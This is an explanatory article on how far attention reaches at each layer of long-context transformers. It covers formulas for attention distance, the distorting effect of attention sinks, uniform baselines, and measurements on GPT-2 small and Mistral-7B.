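# How Far Each Layer Looks: Measuring Connection Distance Across the Depth of Long-Context Transformers

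## Attention layers and the idea of local-to-global processing

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. The text enters as a sequence of short units called tokens, and in every layer a mechanism called attention moves information between them. Because attention links each position in the text with others, a researcher can count the tokens between linked positions and compare layers by the distances they cover. The usual description is that shallow layers, near the input, work locally, on neighbouring words, while deep layers, near the output, work globally, on the whole text.

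### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts English text at about 1.33 tokens per word, so *The Great Gatsby* is roughly 64,000 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Among the models the paper lists, context windows range from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol, which is more than *War and Peace*. In a layer that can access a window of that size, a single connection can span anywhere from one token to several hundred thousand.

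The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for machine translation. In the language models based on it, each layer consists of attention and a feed-forward network that processes every position separately, so only attention carries information from one token to another.

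Both parts add their output to the vector they receive instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. A token's residual stream starts as a representation of the token alone, and every layer adds to it. Each addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Halfway up a 96-layer network such as GPT-3, the vector at the word "bank" may therefore also hold a good deal of information from the sentences before it.

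### How a head computes attention

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so produces three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one token reads from another, and the values are what it reads. For the token at position $i$ the head computes

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

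where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ gives a single number, the score for that pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with the length of the vectors. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights that are all positive and sum to one.

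Both sums stop at position $i$, a restriction called the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it must not have access to later tokens during training. The program sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, and the exponential turns these into weights of zero. The mask also limits distance, so token 10 can reach back at most nine positions, while token 10,000 can reach back 9,999.

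In the three-token sequence "dogs bark loudly", the scaled scores for "loudly" might be 0 with "dogs", 2 with "bark" and 1 with itself. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values of the three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for "loudly" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or (0.33, 0.91). Most of the weight for "loudly" is therefore on the token one position back. "Bark" divides its weight between "dogs" and itself, while "dogs" can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1 whatever the score. The head then multiplies each output by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

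Each head has its own matrices and therefore its own pattern of attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) examines GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads. In the model's lowest layer, Vig and Belinkov found one head that puts most of its weight on the current token and another that spreads its weight about evenly over all earlier tokens. The average distance for that layer lies between the distances for these two heads and may not describe either one.

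### Word order and restricted windows

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on word order. If "dogs" and "bark" changed places, a single layer would compute the same output for "loudly". Models therefore need a position encoding. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary encoding, which is now among the most common. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so the score of a pair depends on the offset between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions.

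Rotary encoding does not in general make the dependency between tokens decay as they move apart, so a preference for near or far tokens in a model that uses it is largely learned. Su and colleagues had listed this decay as one of the encoding's advantages. If it held in general, every layer would lean towards nearby text before any training. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that the decay appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector and disappears when their entries are random. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key for which attention peaks at exactly that distance.

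In sliding-window attention, by contrast, the designers limit each token to reading a fixed number of the most recent tokens, which saves computation and memory. Gemma 4 31B interleaves layers that have a 1,024-token window with layers that can access the whole context. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in September 2026, has 60 sliding-window layers and 10 global ones. In the paper's inventory of documented models, 17 of 27 releases from 2026 combine different mechanisms in one network, compared with 9 of 25 from the previous two years. Many of these alternate local and global attention, while others replace part of the attention with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. In a network with windowed layers, a short distance in those layers reflects the configured window,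 and a plot of distance against depth largely reproduces the designers' arrangement of layers.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In most language models it goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls such a token an attention sink, meaning a token that receives a large share of the attention although its meaning has little to do with the prediction.

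Their evidence came from tests of Llama-2-13B on a book. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, the model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5,158. When they restored the book's first four tokens and kept the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60, so the benefit came mostly from the tokens' position rather than their content. The causal mask helps explain why the first position takes this role. Every later token can attend to it, and, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never updates it, because it has no earlier token to attend to.

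An attention sink lets a head switch itself off. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. The first token's value vector was the smallest of those they plotted, so a large weight on it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In a typical prompt for Llama 405B, almost 80% of all attention went to the first token.

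Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models cannot solve some tasks without an attention sink. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to one solves the same task without a sink.

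*BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images together with text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries structured, global information that affects the output, so the sink is not always empty. Whether or not it is empty, it has a large effect on average distance. If the token at position 5,000 puts 80% of its weight on the first token and the rest on itself, its average distance is about 4,000 tokens, though the head may have contributed almost nothing. Sinks are also unevenly distributed across depth. In short sentences given to Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues saw mostly local attention in the lowest two layers and heavy attention to the first token in all the layers above. An average that includes the sink can therefore rise with depth because many heads in the upper layers are idle.

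### Where the local-to-global expectation came from

The expectation of local-to-global processing comes partly from convolutional networks, where a layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of its input. With filters three positions wide, a unit depends on three positions of the original input after one layer, five after two and seven after three. This range is the unit's receptive field, and the architecture makes it grow with depth. Units in early layers cannot access distant input, so any global processing must happen in later layers.

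Attention removes the constraint that a single layer can connect only nearby positions, and Vaswani and colleagues gave this as a reason for using it. A convolutional network with filters of width $k$ needs roughly $n/k$ layers to link every pair among $n$ positions, while full attention needs only one. Even the lowest layer of such a transformer can connect the last token of a novel with the first, so if it mostly connects neighbours, that is not a limit of the architecture.

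The expectation also drew on early studies of what language models represent at each depth. Many used probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property of the text from one layer's activations and take high accuracy as a sign that the layer represents that property. Vig and Belinkov cite studies from 2018 in which deeper layers captured higher-level constructs, and others from that year suggesting that deeper layers also capture longer-distance relationships. Their own measurements on GPT-2 agreed on both points. For example, the five heads that most strongly favoured determiners (words like "the") were all in the first four layers, and the five that most favoured proper nouns were all in the last three.

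Researchers came to roughly agree that early layers handle syntax, middle layers handle meaning, and the final layers integrate information over a wide stretch of text. Bogdan (2025) calls this view pervasive in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, and notes that most of the layer-by-layer evidence came from older models, often BERT, which Google released in 2018.

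### Distance and function

The idea of local-to-global processing combines two claims. The first is that deep layers connect tokens that are further apart. The second is that deep layers do global processing, meaning that they combine information from across the text into a representation of the whole. Either claim could be true without the other, but they are easy to confuse because integrating a whole document seems to require connections between distant tokens.

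Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes the result. Queries and keys set the attention weights, and distance depends only on those weights. The content depends on the values and the head's output matrix. Rotary encoding does not change how this content is computed. *RoVE* (2026) observes that the matrix which produces the values has no information about where a token lies relative to the token reading it, so a head treats what it takes from five tokens back in the same way as what it takes from five thousand back.

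A short connection can therefore carry global content. A head in layer 40 that reads only the previous token has a distance of one, but the residual stream it reads from has passed through 39 layers and may hold a summary of the page. Bogdan's experiments show the opposite case, a long reach with narrow content. Bogdan gave short phrases such as "A church and organ" to Llama-3.2-3b, a model with 28 layers, and trained classifiers on the activations. Properties of single objects were easiest to decode in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies among four objects in layers 10 to 15, much as the hierarchy predicts. Bogdan then added about 100 words of filler after each phrase and took the activations at the last word. The relation between the two objects was still decodable well above chance, but in deeper layers. Those layers held information from far back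 in the text, but only about whether two nouns in the opening phrase belonged together.

The order was even less tidy in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, where relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33. Probing is also limited because a classifier can find information in a layer even if the model never uses it.

Researchers have tested the two claims in several ways. They calculate distances from the attention weights of trained models, then repeat the calculation on untrained baselines, which have the same architecture but random starting weights, to see how much of the pattern comes from learning. They also vary the training conditions and track how the distances change. To measure effects on the output, they shorten or alter the context and record how the predictions change, or block attention to distant tokens in selected layers and test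 what the model can no longer do.

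## How the distance covered by a layer is calculated

Attention distance is an average of token distances in which each distance counts in proportion to its attention weight. The token that does the reading is the query. For a query at position $i$, in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the distance is

$$D_{\ell,h}(i)=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}\,(i-j)$$

where $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}$ is the weight that the query puts on token $j$. The weights sum to one, so the result is already an average, and any weight on the query's own token counts as distance zero. In a network without a causal mask the sum runs over all positions, and $|i-j|$ replaces $i-j$. The distance for the whole layer is the mean over its $H$ heads and over a set $Q$ of queries:

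$$D_\ell=\frac{1}{H\,|Q|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in Q}D_{\ell,h}(i)$$

Researchers usually average this over many texts as well. Plotted layer by layer, the values of $D_\ell$ form a distance profile.

### A worked example

Suppose a query at position 100 puts 0.6 of its weight on token 1, 0.3 on the previous token and 0.1 on the token ten back. Its mean distance is 0.6 × 99 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 60.7 tokens, although none of its weight is on a token about 61 back. The first token, which is usually an attention sink, contributes 59.4 of that. If it is excluded, the remaining weights are renormalised (divided by their sum, 0.4) to 0.75 and 0.25, and the mean distance drops to 3.25 tokens.

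The other common measures, applied to the same query, differ just as much:

| Measure | All tokens | Without the first token, renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 60.7 | 3.25 |
| Median distance | 99 | 1 |
| Share of weight more than 64 tokens back | 0.6 | 0 |
| Longest connection with a weight above 0.05 | 99 | 10 |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.56 |

### Averaging over heads

If a layer has two heads, one with all its weight on the previous token and one with all its weight 101 tokens back, the layer's mean distance is 51, even though neither head attends at that distance. Two heads that both attend 51 tokens back would give the same mean.

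Aggarwal (2026), in *Prism Transformer*, points out that the distance formula is linear in the attention weights, so averaging the distances of several heads gives the same number as averaging their weights and then measuring the distance. Aggarwal needed this property to compare layers, because the Prism Transformer has fewer heads in its shallow layers than in its deep ones. The same property means that a layer's mean distance doesn't show how distance varies among its heads. Showing that variation requires reporting each head's distance separately.

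### Median, share beyond a cutoff, and entropy

The median distance is the smallest distance from the query that covers at least half of the weight. A small amount of weight on very distant tokens can raise the mean a great deal without changing the median. If a head puts 0.99 of its weight on the previous token and 0.01 on a token 50,000 back, the mean is about 501 and the median is 1. The median does not correct for a sink that holds more than half of the weight, as in the worked example.

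Another option is to choose a cutoff and calculate how much weight falls beyond it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LongAttn*, use such a share to pick out training texts with many long-range dependencies. For a query at position $n$ and a cutoff of $k$ tokens, their measure is

$$DS^{\,n}=\sum_{j\le n-k}\alpha_{n,j}$$

with $k$ set to 8,192 in texts of 32,768 tokens. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, counts a token as far if it is 65 or more positions back in a window of 2,048. A head that always reads 500 tokens back would be entirely long-range by Oskin's cutoff and entirely local by that of Wu and colleagues, so a share means little unless the cutoff comes with it.

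A histogram of weight by distance avoids the choice. *BOSCH* (2026) presents a method for deciding which heads of a trained model can work with a sliding window, and one of its simpler baselines uses such a histogram. For each head, this baseline adds up the weight at each distance, starting from 0, over many texts and divides by the total. The share inside a window of $W$ tokens is the sum of the first $W$ bars. For the layer with two heads above, the histogram would have spikes at 1 and 101.

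*BOSCH* also describes a histogram in which each connection counts by its estimated effect on the model's error $\mathcal{L}$, in place of its weight:

$$\Phi_{i,j}=\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}}\cdot\alpha_{i,j}\right)^2$$

The derivative is the rate at which the error changes when that one weight changes. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, so is the derivative, and the sink adds little to the histogram however much weight it has. This was the strongest of the fixed head-by-head rankings that *BOSCH* tested. But it is a local estimate, accurate for small changes to one weight at a time, and it requires a backward pass through the model.

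Entropy often appears beside these measures, but it measures how widely a head spreads its weight and not how far:

$$E(i)=-\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}\ln\alpha_{i,j}$$

The entropy formula does not include distance. The heads that read 1 and 101 tokens back both have an entropy of zero, because each puts all its weight on one token. A head that spreads its weight evenly over its own token and the seven before it has an entropy of $\ln 8$, about 2.08, but a mean distance of only 3.5.

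In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found a moderate correlation of 0.61 between a head's mean distance and its entropy. But the head with the longest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. It concentrates on single words in repeated phrases, which can occur far apart. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a related measure for Llama-3.3-70B, the "effective attention window", which is the smallest set of positions that holds 95% of the weight. It grew from about 32 positions in contexts of 2,000 tokens to about 140 in contexts of 32,000. These positions need not be adjacent or recent, so the size of the window gives no upper limit on distance.

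### Maximum distance needs a threshold

The softmax function makes every weight positive, so in ordinary attention each query has some connection, however weak, to every earlier token. The longest connection of a query at position 100 is therefore 99 tokens in every head of every layer, even in an untrained network. To get a maximum that differs between layers, a researcher has to set a minimum weight for what counts as a connection.

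The maximum distance can depend heavily on the threshold and on whether the weights are renormalised. In the worked example, excluding the first token leaves weights of 0.3 on the previous token and 0.1 on the token ten back. The maximum distance is 10 with a threshold of 0.05 and 1 with a threshold of 0.2. Renormalising raises the weight of 0.1 to 0.25, which is above the 0.2 threshold, so the maximum is 10 again.

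A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as texts get longer. If a head's last query spreads its attention evenly, each token gets a weight of 0.02 in a text of 50 tokens and 0.001 in a text of 1,000. With a threshold of 0.01, that query has 50 connections in the short text and none in the long one.

One alternative is the peak lag, the distance to the token with the largest attention weight. *BOSCH* measures it from the last token of the answer in a retrieval task and takes the median over all examples. The peak lag needs no threshold, but an attention sink can still determine the result. For the query at position 100, the peak lag is 99 if the first token is included and 1 if it is excluded.

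In some networks each query selects at most one token, so the hop distance is unambiguous whenever a token is selected. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes a network in which a head reads from one earlier position whose key matches the query. If no key matches, the query has no distance. In the largest model, with 834 million parameters, 56 of the 576 heads had no match in the test texts, so any average distance covers at most the other 520 heads.

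### The uniform expectation

A mean distance is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. The simplest standard is the uniform expectation, which is the mean distance that would result if every permitted token were equally likely to be read.

With a causal mask, a query at position $i$ can read at distances 0 to $i-1$, which average $(i-1)/2$. The mean over all positions in a text of $N$ tokens is

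$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{i-1}{2}=\frac{N-1}{4}$$

Without a mask, all $N^2$ ordered pairs of positions are possible, and $2(N-k)$ of them are exactly $k$ apart. The mean is then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}2k(N-k)=\frac{N^2-1}{3N}$$

For $N=512$, these are about 128 and 171 tokens. A layer processing a 512-token text can therefore have an average distance of well over 100 tokens without giving distant tokens more weight than nearby ones.

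The mean distance expected under uniform causal attention grows in proportion to the length of the text. A measured mean of 300 tokens is more than twice the expected distance in a 512-token text, but only about 1% of the 25,000 tokens expected in a 100,000-token text. Dividing the measured distance by the expected distance makes results from texts of different lengths easier to compare. Removing the first token hardly changes the expected distance, which becomes $(N-2)/4$, but it may greatly change the measured distance.

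### Long maximums by chance

Maximum distances need a standard of comparison even more than means do, since a single connection decides the result. Take a network without a mask in which each of the $N$ positions selects one position at random. Any given ordered pair then forms a hop with probability $1/N$. The number of pairs at least $d$ apart is the sum of $2(N-k)$ from $k=d$ to $N-1$, which is $(N-d)(N-d+1)$, so the expected number of hops of at least $d$ tokens is

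$$\frac{(N-d)(N-d+1)}{N}$$

In a text of 512 tokens, this gives an expected 1.7 hops of 483 tokens or more per layer, with about an 82% chance of at least one. The longest hop that *Pointer* (Li, 2025) reports, 483 tokens, would therefore be unremarkable in a text of that length. With a causal mask, the expected number is about half as large, because half of the long hops would lead forwards.

The maximum also rises with the amount of text. Over 100 texts of 512 tokens, where the longest possible hop is 511 tokens, a layer that selects at random should produce about 1.2 hops of 510 tokens or more. A maximum close to $N$ is therefore weak evidence of long-range processing. Counting the hops that exceed a given distance and comparing that count with the formula is more informative.

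### Queries with little history

The causal mask limits early queries to short distances, whatever the head does. If these queries count as much as late ones, they lower the average in every layer and make the layers look more alike.

Aggarwal used 1,024-token texts and kept only the queries in the second half, from position 513 on, each of which has at least 512 earlier tokens available. This also raises the average distance expected under uniform attention from about 256 tokens to about 384. Distances measured this way are not comparable with those that include all queries, even for the same model and text.

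Wu and colleagues instead assign a share of zero to every query with too little history to reach the cutoff, and include these queries in the average. With a cutoff at a quarter of the text, the first quarter of the queries contributes nothing, so the highest possible score is 0.75, and uniform attention would score about 0.40. The zeros don't affect the ranking of texts of equal length, but they make the score lower than the average over only the queries that have distant tokens to attend to, which would be 0.54 for uniform attention.

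A third approach is to measure at a few fixed positions. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) calculate entropy at positions 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000 of long documents, so that every model has the same amount of preceding text at each point.

The number of tokens available to a query also affects studies that measure attention weight at a fixed distance. Under uniform attention, a query at position $i$ gives each token a weight of $1/i$, so later queries give less to each. Only later queries can reach 100 tokens back. If the average includes every query with enough history, the average weight in a 512-token text is 56% lower on the token 100 back than on the token 5 back, even if the head has no preference for near tokens. Dangal and Shakya (2026) acknowledge as a limitation of *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based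 Intervention* that part of the decline they study comes from this kind of arithmetic.

### Removing the sink

Most studies exclude attention sinks in some way, but they define sinks differently. Vig and Belinkov dropped the weight on the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention on average and over 97% in some heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also treats only the first position as a sink, and compares its share of attention with $1/T$, the share each of $T$ tokens would receive if attention were split evenly. Bertsch and colleagues treat the first 100 tokens of the visible context as sinks.

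Oskin's rule is the broadest. It excludes the marker that opens the sequence, the first 64 positions, all line breaks, and any other token that receives more than 5% of the attention in the window. In Mistral-7B, about 60% of all attention went to these tokens. The share was 84% in layer 2 but only 35–39% in layers 0 and 13, so the rule removes much more attention from some layers than from others.

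A broad rule may also exclude meaningful connections. If a query at position 100 attends to a name at position 40, Vig and Belinkov's rule keeps the connection, while Bertsch's and Oskin's rules both treat it as part of the sink. The first 64 positions are only 3% of a 2,048-token window, but in the sentences that Vig and Belinkov used, which averaged 28 tokens, Oskin's rule would have left almost nothing to measure.

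A narrow rule has the opposite weakness, since it leaves line breaks and other tokens that act as sinks in the average. Aggarwal's formula sums over every token, including the first. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the first layer, where sinks are weaker. They also subtract a penalty for uneven weights, so that a few tokens with very high weights cannot give a text a high score. Measuring only the first layer works for selecting texts, but it rules out comparing layers.

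After excluding the sink, researchers also have to decide how to average queries that have different amounts of weight left. Suppose a second query, also at position 100, puts 0.95 on the first token and 0.05 on a token 50 back. Renormalising its remaining weight gives a distance of 50, and averaging that with the 3.25 from the worked example gives 26.6. Vig and Belinkov's formula divides the summed distances of all queries by their summed weights, so a query counts in proportion to the weight it has left. For these two queries, this gives (1.3 + 2.5) / (0.4 + 0.05), or 8.4.

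Renormalising gives a query with almost all its weight on sinks the same influence as any other query. Vig and Belinkov renormalised when they calculated entropy, so they left out queries with more than 90% of their weight on the first token. Such queries are common in some heads. In Mistral-7B, under Oskin's broader definition of a sink, the median head puts at least 90% of its weight on sinks for 3.8% of queries, and a quarter of the heads do so for more than 22.6%.

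Another problem with leaving the sink in is that its size can vary by accident. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports three training runs with the same architecture, data and schedule in which the first position received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention. For a query at position 1,000, a 45.5% share adds about 455 tokens to the mean distance, while an 8.9% share adds about 89. Two runs of the same design could therefore have very different distance profiles even if they attend to the rest of the text in the same way.

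### The anomaly at distance 100

Dangal and Shakya encountered the attention sink while measuring how attention weakens with distance. For GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, they sampled queries from texts of up to 512 tokens and averaged, over all layers and heads, the attention weight on the token exactly $d$ positions before the query. They expressed the result as a percentage decline from the weight at a distance of five tokens.

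Compared with a token five back, a token 95 back received 91% less attention in GPT-2, 87% less in LLaMA and 81% less in OPT. A token 100 back received only 15% less in GPT-2, and it received 267% more in LLaMA and 157% more in OPT.

The average weight was higher at distance 100 because of how the queries were sampled. At exactly that distance, some of the target tokens were the first token of the text. Very few such cases are enough to distort an average of small numbers. In LLaMA, the average weight was about 0.0014 at distance 95 and about 0.040 at distance 100. If the first token took 60% of a query's attention, one affected query in fifteen would account for the whole difference.

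Dangal and Shakya left distance 100 out of their analysis. They could instead have excluded the first token as a target, which would have kept the remaining queries at that distance. The jump was easy to notice because they plotted each distance separately. If they had taken a mean over all distances, the same weight on the first token would have raised the result without any visible sign.

### Storing the weights of a long text

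The number of attention weights grows with the square of the text length. At 100,000 tokens, one head has a table of 100,000 × 100,000 weights. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Stream* that this table takes 20 GB at two bytes per weight. They put the total for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers of 8 heads, at 3.84 TB, but 34 × 8 × 20 GB is 5.44 TB. Omitting the half of each table that the causal mask sets to zero would reduce this to about 2.7 TB. At a million tokens, all of these memory sizes would be a hundred times larger.

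With a causal mask, the mean distance equals $i-\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}\,j$, the query's position minus the weighted average of the positions it attends to. That average has the same form as a head's output, with position numbers in place of value vectors, so a program can calculate it block by block without storing the whole table of attention weights. The same method works for histograms of distance and for the share of attention beyond a cutoff. The computing time still grows with the square of the sequence length.

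*BOSCH* describes a way to estimate the share of attention inside a window without comparing the query with every distant token. The method calculates the scores inside the window exactly. To estimate the total for tokens further back, it samples a few keys just outside the window and assumes that the distant scores follow a normal distribution with the sample's mean and variance. The sample normally excludes the first token, so the estimate largely misses the weight on a sink there.

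Rosser and colleagues' method, Stream, searches for the strongest connections and stores only those. It divides the text into blocks, for instance of 32 tokens, which is roughly a sentence. For each block of queries it then proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the earlier text into $k$ equal stretches and cuts each of them in half.
2. It scores each half by the largest dot product between any query in the block and any key in one representative block from that half.
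3. It keeps the $k$ halves with the highest scores, cuts them in half again, and repeats this until only $k$ single blocks are left.

The time this takes grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, and the memory grows in proportion to it. The program looks for the smallest $k$ at which the model, restricted to the selected blocks, still produces the same two consecutive tokens as it did without the restriction. This removed 97–99% of all connections on reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and 90–96% on retrieval tests.

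Stream's selection could serve as the threshold that a maximum distance needs, with every block it keeps counting as a connection. However, Stream selects blocks by rank, so even a head with no clear preference ends up with $k$ connected blocks. Distances are accurate only to within one block, and the search can miss an important block if the representative of its stretch scores poorly. Rosser and colleagues also stress that the method makes no causal claims, and two matching tokens are a modest test of whether the model still works as before.

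Two features of Stream would affect a distance profile. First, $k$ is the same for all queries, so Stream prunes a larger share of the blocks available to later queries, which can have the longest connections. With $k=6$, a query block with 10 blocks to choose from keeps 60% of them, and one with 300 keeps 2%. Second, Rosser and colleagues recommend leaving the first three layers unpruned, because attention there is denser and pruning it damages the model. If they are left unpruned, a profile built from Stream's output would compare complete attention in those layers with a small selection in all the others.

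## Attention distances observed in trained language models

*Latest Exact Match Attention*, from September 2026, still states that attention distance tends to grow with depth in transformers, citing the 2019 study by Vig and Belinkov. That study covered one small model reading single sentences. Later measurements, mostly on larger models and longer texts, show several other patterns of distance across layers.

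### GPT-2 small on single sentences

Vig and Belinkov calculated the mean attention distance for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which was not in GPT-2's training data. The sentences were about 28 tokens long. With the first token excluded, distances were greatest in the deepest layers.

The increase is not steady. Distance was shortest in layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0, as most of these studies do) and longer in layers 0 and 1. Vig and Belinkov think this is probably because many heads in the two lowest layers spread their attention widely over the sentence. The head with the longest distance, the one that follows repeated phrases, is in layer 5, near the middle. Distance also varied greatly between heads in the same layer. The standard deviation across heads was 3.6 tokens, compared with a mean distance of about 6.4 for uniform attention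 in a sentence of average length.

Layers differ in how far their heads attend and in what determines which tokens they attend to. Many heads in the lowest layers attend by position and have nearly the same pattern in every sentence. Some deep heads follow specific relations between words, so the length of their connections depends on the sentence. One head in layer 10 connects an acronym to the phrase it abbreviates, and one in layer 11 connects the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun, probably because that noun helps predict the verb that comes next.

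Attention in layers 2 to 4, which had the shortest distances, also best matched grammatical dependencies, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Much of this match follows from distance alone, so it does not establish that these layers work locally because they process syntax. Adjacent tokens in these sentences had a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, compared with 2% for tokens ten apart. The best-matching head in the model attends to the previous token, whatever the words are.

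In sentences this short, the longest connections only link one part of a sentence to another. GPT-2's deepest layers reach further than its middle layers within a sentence, but the results don't show whether they would also do so across a page or a chapter. Vig and Belinkov wanted to repeat the analysis on much longer texts.

### A census of Mistral-7B on novels

Oskin's census, published in November 2026, covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. The texts were 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels, with 102,400 queries in total. Instead of calculating a mean distance, Oskin sorted each head's attention by where the token it reads stands in relation to the query. These are the shares for the whole model after removal of the sinks:

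| Token that the head reads | Share of remaining attention |
|---|---|
| The query's own token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | 3.4% |
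| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence and paragraph starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

The table merges some of the smaller categories. Oskin counts twelve operations, although the published shares list thirteen. Distant function words, such as articles, are treated as a remainder that fits none of the operations. Induction means reading the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Ahab" followed "Captain" on an earlier page and the current token is "Captain", an induction head reads "Ahab". The first five rows make up what Oskin calls routing, the gathering of nearby information, and together hold just over half of the attention.

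The last three rows are defined by what the token is and can include both near and far tokens, so the share of attention 65 or more tokens back is between 36% and 47%. If attention were uniform, that share would be roughly 85% in a window of this length. Mistral-7B as a whole therefore strongly favours nearby text.

This preference is about equally strong at every depth. Oskin divided the layers into groups and found that in every group, routing accounted for 48–57% of the attention, distant content words for 18–19%, and distant function words for 13–22%. If shallow layers worked locally and deep layers globally, the share of routing should be much higher near the input than near the output.

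Mean distance can still rise while the share of attention on far tokens stays constant. Suppose two layers each have 36% of their attention on far tokens, which are about 100 tokens back in the first layer and about 1,500 in the second. The far tokens add 36 tokens to the first layer's mean distance and 540 to the second's, but the census would show no difference between the two layers.

Few individual heads specialise either. For the median head, the largest category holds only 23% of the attention. When Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local, while 674 mixed local attention with attention to distant content and function words. Distant content words were the largest category for 490 heads. Every layer has some of these heads, with an average of 18 per layer in layers 15 to 22 and 14 elsewhere.

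### Which connections help to predict the next token

Attention weights alone don't show whether a connection is useful. Oskin therefore tested whether the positions that heads attend to help to forecast the model's next token. The test started with a simple forecaster that uses only the words in the text. Oskin then added a copying rule based on a group of heads, usually the 16 that carry most of a given operation:

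1. Among the tokens these heads attend to, find an earlier occurrence of the current token.
2. Predict that the token that followed it then will also come next now.

The score is how much more often, in percentage points, the forecast matches Mistral-7B's own top prediction. Oskin chose the heads on one half of the novels and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves, giving about 470,000 test positions. A second version of the rule predicted the token immediately after the attended passage, but none of the best heads worked that way.

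| How the rule chooses what to copy | Gain, first test | Gain, second test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads that read distant content | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| 16 heads that read 17–64 tokens back | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 16 heads that read distant function words | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Heads that read the query's own token, the previous token or 9–16 back | at most 0.08 | at most 0.08 |
| All 1,024 heads combined, without sinks | 0.77 | 0.38 |
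| Latest occurrence of the token, ignoring attention | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The heads that read nearby tokens account for much of the attention but add almost nothing to the forecast. Even those reading 17–64 tokens back add less than the latest occurrence, which uses no information from the model. Local attention may still be useful. Oskin interprets it as building up the information held at the current position, for example by combining a noun with its adjective. A rule that only copies words cannot detect this.

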